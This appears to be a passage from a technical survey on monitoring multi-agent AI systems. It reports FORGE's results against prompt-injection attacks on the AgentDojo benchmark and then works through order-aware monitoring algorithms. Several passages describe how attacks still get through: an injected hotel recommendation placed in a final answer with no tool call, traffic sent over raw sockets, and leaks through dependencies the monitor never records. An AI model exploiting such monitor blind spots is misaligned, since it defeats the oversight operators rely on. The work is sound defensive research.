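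### Results on AgentDojo

Palumbo and colleagues compared two sets of rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in tool outputs. The first set follows FIDES, an earlier system for controlling information flow, and blocks consequential actions once the agent's context contains untrusted text. The second set traces individual arguments, so it can allow a payment after the agent has read untrusted text if, for example, the user asked for a payment and named the recipient.

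The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Every setting had five rounds, each with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs. In every setting below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool outputs.

| Protection | Ordinary tasks completed | User's task completed under attack | Attacks scored as successful | Successes excluding fully blocked attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
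| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, context rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| FORGE, argument rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The last column is the better measure of harm, because AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocked every call the attacker wanted. The argument rules were about as secure as the context rules and let the agent complete nearly twice as many ordinary tasks. They still reduced completion by about 21 percentage points compared with repeating the request alone. The tool filter, which has a language model choose the permitted tools from the user's request, reduced it by only about 10 points but let more attacks through.

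In a separate customer-service test with 32 agents running at once, the median delay from FORGE's checks, as measured by the agent's software, was 0.72 milliseconds. Blocking an action can add more time because the agent has to try something else. On AgentDojo, the mean run took 7.70 seconds with the argument rules and 5.93 seconds without FORGE.

### When the recorded dependencies are wrong

FORGE is guaranteed to block every action its rules forbid, provided it intercepts every relevant action and records every relevant event and dependency. The first condition fails when an action takes a route that FORGE doesn't check. All 10 attacks that still succeeded in the last row of the table came from one travel task, in which the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel. The agent did this in its final answer, without a tool call for FORGE to block. FORGE also doesn't check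 data that an agent's program sends through a raw network socket.

A rule can miss an influence on an agent's action if the graph omits a dependency. Palumbo and colleagues describe OpenClaw, a personal assistant that talks to different people but keeps one shared memory. Something a user says about their health in a private chat could come up when their manager asks about scheduling. If the graph doesn't record that the answer depends on the shared memory, a rule against such leaks can't trace the answer back to the private chat. To solve this, they divided the assistant into four agents with separate memories that communicate only through a tool FORGE checks.

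CPL has a similar gap because its charts connect agents only through messages. If the Coder edits a file and the Tester reads it, the chart shows no influence unless the file store has its own lifeline and each read and write appears as a message. People can also carry information between agents without leaving any record.

Timing can also leave the graph incomplete. FORGE assumes that it has recorded all the events a method produces before any other event uses them. If a method starts several tasks at once and they send messages that FORGE doesn't observe separately, FORGE may judge an action before recording something that influenced it.

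If a monitor records too many dependencies, it instead blocks harmless actions. FORGE treats a model's output as depending on every message in the model's context, because nobody can tell which ones affected it. If an agent has read a confidential file and an untrusted web page, the rule about tainted secrets then blocks even an external lunch invitation from the same conversation. This imprecision largely explains why the context rules allowed so few ordinary tasks. The argument rules avoid some of it by checking where a particular value came from.

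Palumbo and colleagues call extra dependencies conservative because they can lead to stronger blocking. This is true for rules that forbid an influence, but not always for rules that require one. If a protected action must have an approval in its causal past, a false dependency on an approval lets the action through.

Even a correct dependency may not prove what a rule is meant to ensure. In another test, FORGE prevented a coding agent from publishing until a security scan had passed after every edit. As printed, the rule checks only that the scan depends on the edit, which is true of any scan the agent requests with the edit in its context, even one that didn't examine the edited file. The rule should also compare the scanned files with the edited ones.

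## When the order is unknown: giving a verdict over all possible orders

Operators cannot always record or enforce the order that a rule depends on. If the log does not determine the order, a monitor can evaluate the rule on every ordering of the log's trace and report one of three results: every ordering satisfies the rule, every ordering violates it, or the verdict is order-dependent, meaning some orderings satisfy the rule and others violate it.

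Robert Cooper and Keith Marzullo introduced a similar distinction in 1991 for debugging distributed programs. A condition on the state of the whole system "possibly" held if some ordering of the recorded events passes through a state where it is true, and "definitely" held if every ordering does. In these terms, a rule with an order-dependent verdict was possibly but not definitely broken.

The log-order rule, which forbids external email after a confidential read, fits their scheme directly. An ordering of a finished log breaks the rule exactly when, at some point, A has read a confidential file and B still has an external email to send. For many other rules, the verdict also depends on the order in which events happened, so knowing which events have happened so far is not enough.

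### The closed rules just above and below

Two trace-closed rules determine the three-way verdict. The outer rule accepts a log if the original rule accepts at least one of its orderings. It is the smallest closed rule that contains the original, because a closed rule that accepts one ordering of a log must accept them all. *Reordering Derivatives of Trace Closures of Regular Languages (Full Version)* calls it the trace closure. The inner rule accepts a log only if the original rule accepts all of its orderings, and it is the largest closed rule inside the original. A program that can compute outer rules can also compute the inner rule, by negating the original rule, computing the outer rule of that negation, and negating the result.

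If the inner rule accepts a log, every ordering satisfies the original rule. If the outer rule rejects the log, every ordering violates the original rule. Otherwise, the verdict depends on the order. A rule is closed exactly when its outer and inner rules are the same.

The outer rule for the log-order rule is the hand-over rule, which forbids a read, then a hand-over, then an email. If a log contains that sequence, the read comes before the email in every ordering, so the log-order rule rejects every ordering. If it doesn't, no email has to come after a read. The log-order rule then accepts an ordering that puts all the emails and everything that must precede them first, and the reads and all other events afterwards.

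The inner rule has to exclude every log in which a read could have come before an email. It therefore requires every email to come before every read, with a hand-over between them. Logs with no reads or no emails satisfy it. The formula ¬F⟨r⟩F⟨e⟩ expresses the same rule in the trace logic Leucker uses.

| Log | Its orderings | Outer rule | Inner rule | Verdict on the log-order rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
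| ehr | ehr | accepts | accepts | satisfied in every ordering |
| er | er, re | accepts | rejects | order-dependent |
| rhe | rhe | rejects | rejects | violated in every ordering |

Running the automata for the two closed rules together gives a monitor with seven states, starting in S0.

| State | What has happened | On r | On h | On e | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | no read, and no email since the last hand-over | S2 | S0 | S1 | satisfied |
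| S1 | no read, but an email since the last hand-over | D1 | S0 | S1 | satisfied |
| S2 | a read, with no hand-over after it | S2 | S3 | D1 | satisfied |
| S3 | a read, then a hand-over | S3 | S3 | V | satisfied |
| D1 | a read and an email in unknown order, with no hand-over after the read | D1 | D2 | D1 | order-dependent |
| D2 | the same, with a hand-over after the read | D2 | D2 | V | order-dependent |
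| V | a read, then a hand-over, then an email | V | V | V | violated |

The log hrreh ends in D2, so its verdict is order-dependent. If B then sends another email, the monitor moves to V, because that email comes after the reads in every ordering.

In this monitor the verdict can only get worse, but under some safety rules it can improve. Suppose a rule requires an account search before any order lookup, and the two calls are independent. A log that contains only the lookup has one possible ordering, which violates the rule. If the search is the next entry, the verdict changes to "order-dependent", since the search may have happened first. For a rule that requires an earlier event, the monitor should therefore not treat a violation as final until the lookup is followed by an event that depends on both kinds of call. Rules that only forbid a sequence don't have this problem, because removing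 events from an acceptable ordering leaves it acceptable.

### Choosing which version to enforce

An operator who wrote the log-order rule to restrict influence should enforce the outer rule, since a read can't affect an email that is unordered with it. The choice is harder when real time matters, as in the rule against using a credential after its revocation. The outer rule misses every use that came after the revocation but isn't linked to it by a chain of dependent events. The inner rule catches those uses but also flags legitimate ones that came shortly before the revocation.

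Let p be the probability that the true order broke the rule, M the cost of missing a violation and F the cost of a false alarm. Raising an alarm on an order-dependent log has the lower expected cost when pM > (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F / (F + M).

If missing the misuse of a credential is 99 times as bad as making a needless check, the operator should investigate whenever the probability of misuse exceeds 1 per cent.

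The share of orderings that break the rule is a poor estimate of this probability. With ten reads, ten emails and no hand-over, only one of the 184,756 orderings satisfies the log-order rule, the one with all the emails first. But if B usually finishes before A starts, that ordering may be the most likely one. The estimate should be based on what the operator knows about timing.

Enforcing the inner rule by blocking actions can block harmless ones. In state S1, the monitor would have to block A's next read because B sent an email that might have come after it. A could not read confidential files again until the next hand-over. The inner rule is therefore better suited to reviewing finished logs, or to events as rare as revocations. An operator can also use both rules, for example by stopping the agents when every ordering breaks the safety rule and sending logs to a person when the verdict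 depends on the order.

### Rules whose closure needs unlimited memory

Some rules with small automata have no finite automaton for their outer rule. For example, if a and b are independent, the outer rule for (ab)\*, any number of repetitions of ab, must check for equally many a's and b's, which takes unlimited counting. *Predictive Monitoring against Pattern Regular Languages* points out that with three mutually independent events, the outer rule for (abc)\* is not even context-free, so an automaton with a stack could not check it either.

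In a more realistic example, a main agent makes database writes of two kinds, a and b, and a backup agent must immediately repeat each a as a′ and each b as b′. The rule is (aa′ + bb′)\*, where + means "or". If the main agent's writes are independent of the backup's, the outer rule accepts every log in which the backup makes the same writes in the same order, however far behind it is. A monitor that receives all of the main agent's writes first must store the whole sequence.

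Farzan and Mathur (2026) state in *Parametrizing Reads-From Equivalence for Predictive Monitoring* that, for a rule like this, any method that reads the log once needs memory proportional to the log's length. The result also covers every broader notion of reordering that includes trace equivalence and preserves what each thread reads. The printed theorem gives the rule as (ab + a′b′)\*, which must be a misprint, because each agent's own events cannot swap and so a finite automaton can recognise that rule's closure under reordering. The intended example pairs events across agents.

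An algorithm can decide whether an outer rule has a finite automaton only if the independence relation is transitive once every event also counts as related to itself. The kinds of event then fall into groups, and two neighbouring events can be swapped exactly when they belong to the same group. The condition fails whenever two dependent events of one agent are both independent of some event of another agent. This happens with the Coder and the Tester, and probably in most declarations for several agents.

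For an individual rule, a sufficient condition is often easier to check. A stretch of log is connected if its events cannot be split into two groups such that every event in one is independent of every event in the other. A regular expression is star-connected if every part under a \* matches only connected stretches. *Reordering Derivatives* shows that the closure of a star-connected expression always has a finite automaton. The expression (ab)\* is not star-connected when a and b are independent, because ab is not connected.

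A rule that fails the condition can still have a closure that a finite automaton recognizes. For example, when a and b are independent, the rule (ab)\*(a\* + b\*) has no star-connected expression, but its closure has a one-state automaton because every log of a's and b's can be rearranged into ab pairs followed by the leftover a's or b's.

### Checking every ordering of a single log

A monitor can still evaluate all orderings of one particular log when the outer rule has no finite automaton. Researchers call this predictive monitoring. The monitor checks whether some reordering of the observed log belongs to a given set of logs, usually the violations. To give a three-way verdict, it must do this check for both the violations and the acceptable logs.

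*Predictive Monitoring against Pattern Regular Languages* describes a general algorithm that Alberto Bertoni, Giancarlo Mauri and Nicoletta Sabadini published in 1989. It works through the downward-closed sets of events, which are the configurations of the trace logics. For each set, the algorithm records which states the rule's automaton could be in after those events, in any permitted order:

1. For the empty set, record the start state.
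2. For a larger set, consider each event that could have come last. Take the states recorded for the set without that event, and add the states the automaton moves to from them.
3. Look at the states recorded for the full set.

If all the states for the full set of events are accepting, the rule is satisfied in every ordering. If none are, it is violated in every ordering. If only some are, the verdict depends on the order. A single pass therefore determines both whether the order matters and, if it doesn't, what the verdict is.

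For the log-order rule and the log hrreh, the automaton is in N (no read yet) after the first hand-over. The table shows the possible states after that, where R means a read has occurred and V means a violation.

| Reads so far | Email not yet sent | Email sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | N | N |
| 1 | R | R or V |
| 2 | R | R or V |

After one read and the email, the automaton is in V if the read came first and in R if the email came first. The last hand-over changes neither state, so the full set ends with both an accepting and a rejecting state.

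The algorithm saves work because many orderings pass through the same sets. The 184,756 orderings of ten reads and ten emails pass through only 11 × 11 = 121 sets, since the numbers of reads and emails so far determine the set. Adding a third independent chain of ten events raises the count to only 1,331 sets.

For a log of n events and a fixed rule, the algorithm takes O(n^α) time and memory, where α is the size of the largest group of event kinds that are all independent of one another. This is typically the number of agents. α is 2 for r, h and e, and also for the Coder and the Tester. Even when α is 2, a million events split equally between two agents that never interact produce about 250 billion sets.

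Regular hand-overs reduce this number. Two agents with 1,000 events each and no interaction have 1,002,001 sets. If they share a hand-over after every ten events each, the total is 12,100. After an event that depends on everything before it, a monitor can discard the earlier sets and keep only the possible states of the automaton.

A much faster general algorithm is unlikely. *Predictive Monitoring against Pattern Regular Languages* proves that, for any ε > 0, an algorithm that handled every LTL-expressible rule in time O(n^(α−ε)) would contradict the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. This conjecture says roughly that, for logical formulas with long clauses, no test of satisfiability is much faster than trying every assignment of truth values. (The printed version refers to clauses with three literals, for which much faster tests are known, but the proof needs only the standard version.)

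The proof starts from a search problem. Given α lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, the task is to choose one vector from each list so that, at every coordinate, at least one chosen vector has a zero. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm can do this in time O(n^(α−ε)), even when the vectors are short.

Each list becomes the log of one agent. The agent goes through its vectors in turn, recording an event for each coordinate that is zero and a separator after each vector. The rule checks for an unbroken stretch with one or more events for the first coordinate, then one or more for the second, and so on to the last. The separators prevent an agent from combining zeros from two of its vectors, so an ordering with such a stretch exists exactly when the search problem has a solution. There are n^α ways to choose one vector from each agent, and a faster monitor would solve the search problem faster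 than is believed possible.

### Forbidden sequences in linear time

The lower bound relies on a rule about unbroken stretches of log, but many rules forbid a few events in a given order with anything allowed between them, as the log-order and hand-over rules do. *Predictive Monitoring against Pattern Regular Languages* calls the set of logs that contain such a sequence a pattern language. It gives an algorithm for pattern languages that reads the log once, takes time proportional to the log's length, and uses an amount of memory that doesn't grow with the log.

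The algorithm relies on three facts:

- Some ordering puts a set of chosen events in the order of the pattern exactly when no chosen event has to come after one that follows it in the pattern. It is enough to check the events in pairs.
- To find out whether a new event must come after an earlier one, the algorithm needs only the kinds of event that have depended on the earlier event so far, directly or through others. The new event depends on it if its own kind depends on any of these.
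- Among several events of the same kind, only the latest matters, because whatever must come after the latest must also come after the others.

In the log er, the algorithm stores the email with the set {e}. The read doesn't depend on e, so it could have come first, and the log-order rule may have been broken. In ehr, the hand-over enlarges the set to {e, h}. The read depends on h, so it must come after the email, and no ordering breaks the rule.

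The printed algorithm contains a slip that needs correcting in any implementation. It stores events only in arrangements that correspond to a beginning of the pattern. In er, the email arrives first but is the second item of the pattern, so the printed version never stores it and misses the possible violation. The lemmas behind the algorithm allow arrangements of any selection of the pattern's items. If the items are all different, a pattern of two items has four such arrangements, a pattern of three has 15, and a pattern of five has 325.

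The algorithm shows whether any ordering contains the pattern, but a three-way verdict also requires knowing whether any ordering avoids it. The logs that avoid a pattern have a star-connected expression, although they don't form a pattern language. For the log-order rule, the expression is (h + e)\* + (h + e)\* r (r + h)\*, which covers logs without a read and logs with no email after the first read. It is star-connected because each \* repeats only single events, which are always connected. The same construction works for longer patterns, so any rule that forbids one such sequence has a finite-state monitor that can give all three verdicts.

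### How the two algorithms performed

PatternTrack implements the linear-time algorithm, using vector clocks to compare events. *Predictive Monitoring against Pattern Regular Languages* tested it against the algorithm of Bertoni and colleagues on logs of multi-threaded Java programs. The logs from five open-source projects contained no violation as recorded, but PatternTrack found an ordering with the forbidden sequence for each project.

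| Project | Forbidden sequence | Events | Threads | PatternTrack | Bertoni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logstash-logback-encoder | writing to a buffer after closing it | 587 | 3 | 23 ms | 64 ms |
| jfreechart | changing a collection during a loop over it | 2,753 | 3 | 63 ms | 683 ms |
| zmq-appender | changing a map during a loop over it | 10,742 | 8 | 168 ms | out of memory |
| exp4j | adding one item during a bulk addition | 1,420 | 3 | 56 ms | 171 ms |
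| antlrworks | mixing two methods' updates to the same fields | 1,027 | 3 | 76 ms | 379 ms |

The jfreechart sequence is a real bug that can crash the program. In antlrworks, the predicted ordering was harmless, because the pattern refers to the calls and not to when they change the data. It did suggest a harmful ordering, but trace equivalence does not allow that one. A monitor for agents could make the same kind of mistake if the log records when an agent issued a call but not when the call took effect.

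A larger test used 33 logs with between about 1,000 and 739 million events. It used ten random patterns for each log, five with three items and five with five items. Each run was limited to three hours and 256 GB of memory. PatternTrack completed all 330 runs, the slowest in 51 minutes. The published tables show that the older algorithm completed only 76.

On the longest log, PatternTrack took between 19 seconds and 3 minutes 20 seconds. Both algorithms stopped at the first match, so these times partly reflect how early a match appeared. The number of threads mattered as much as the length of the log. On two logs with about 5,500 events from 101 threads, the older algorithm always timed out, while PatternTrack finished in less than a tenth of a second.

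The older algorithm can handle a log of a few thousand events from two or three agents. It also handles rules that are not patterns and can return any of the three verdicts. PatternTrack is useful for long logs, many agents or continuous monitoring.

### Looking beyond the events in the log

The orderings of a recorded trace don't always include every order in which the agents could have acted. Suppose agent A reads a file (r) and then uses a shared printer (x), and then agent B uses the same printer (y) and sends an email (e). The two uses of the printer are dependent, so r comes before e in every ordering of rxye. But B might have printed and emailed before A did anything. If a rule requires the read to come before the email, the recorded run passes in every ordering, even though the same agents could break the rule in another run.

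*Predictive Monitoring with Strong Trace Prefixes* (Ang and Mathur, 2024) extends the search to such cases by dividing dependence into two kinds. A strong dependence, such as the order of one agent's steps, means that the later event can occur only if the earlier one has. A weak dependence, such as taking turns with a lock, fixes the order of two events only when both occur. The search may drop an event if no remaining event strongly depends on it. In the example, it can drop x, leaving r, y and e, and then put the email before the read.

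This method can also predict deadlocks. Suppose A locks file 1 and then file 2, while B locks file 2 and then file 1. If A finishes before B starts, both succeed, and no ordering of the whole trace shows a problem. If the search is extended to cover parts of the trace, it can keep only each agent's first lock and find the deadlock, where each waits for the other forever. Ang and Mathur show that the extended search needs essentially the same time and memory as the search over the whole trace, and that constant memory is enough for it whenever it is enough for the original.

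For a monitor of agents, this result is evidence only about what might happen, because the omitted events did take place in the recorded run. A violation found this way is a reason to fix the system before the next run, but it shouldn't change the verdict on the current one.

### Bounded reorderings

If a rule isn't a pattern and the log is too long for the general algorithm, a monitor can search only some of the orderings. The simplest way to limit the search is to cap the number of swaps. Farzan and Mathur show that, for any fixed k, a finite automaton can recognize the logs within k permitted swaps of a log that a finite-state rule accepts. For k = 1, the automaton can have one copy of the rule for the events before the swap, halfway states that record which event must come next, and a second copy of the rule for the events after the swap. For the log-order rule, this takes 3 + 6 + 3 =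 12 states.

A few swaps change the order only slightly, however, since moving ten emails ahead of ten reads already takes 100. Farzan and Mathur therefore propose k-sliced reorderings, which divide the log into k + 1 subsequences and join them end to end. Each subsequence keeps its internal order but can draw events from anywhere in the log. With k = 1, the emails can form one subsequence and the reads the other, which gives the same result as the 100 swaps. Producing the alternating log erer… from the same original log requires k = 10.

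Sliced reorderings must preserve the order of each thread's events and which write each read gets its value from. As k grows, the method covers every reordering that meets these two conditions. The conditions permit some changes that trace equivalence forbids. Suppose agent A overwrites a scratch file and reads it back, and then agent B does the same. B's two steps can move before A's, since each agent still reads its own text, but no series of swaps between independent events produces this order, because the two writes are dependent. The final contents of the file would differ, so an operator who cares about them should add an event that reads the file at the end.

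For any fixed k, a finite automaton can recognise the logs that have a k-sliced reordering in a given finite-state set, such as the violations of a rule. The automaton guesses which subsequence each event belongs to, checks that the rearrangement is permitted, and simulates the rule on all the subsequences at once. Since the starting state of each later subsequence is not yet known, it tracks the result for every possible starting state and joins the results at the end.

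The memory this takes doesn't depend on the length of the log, but it can be very large. For a rule with m states, the last part of the automaton alone has m^((k+1)m) states. That is 729 for the log-order rule with one slice, and 10³⁰ for a ten-state rule with two. A program needs to store only the states it reaches, but Farzan and Mathur report no experiments, so it is unknown how many states a program would reach in practice.

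The direction of the search also affects how much memory the monitor needs. A monitor can check in constant memory whether some k-sliced reordering of the recorded log breaks the rule. The opposite check is whether the recorded log is a k-sliced reordering of one that breaks the rule. Farzan and Mathur prove that this check can take memory proportional to the length of the log, even for one slice and a very simple rule.

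With either limit, any violation the search finds occurs in a possible ordering, provided the declared dependencies are correct. If the search finds none, an ordering outside the limit may still break the rule.
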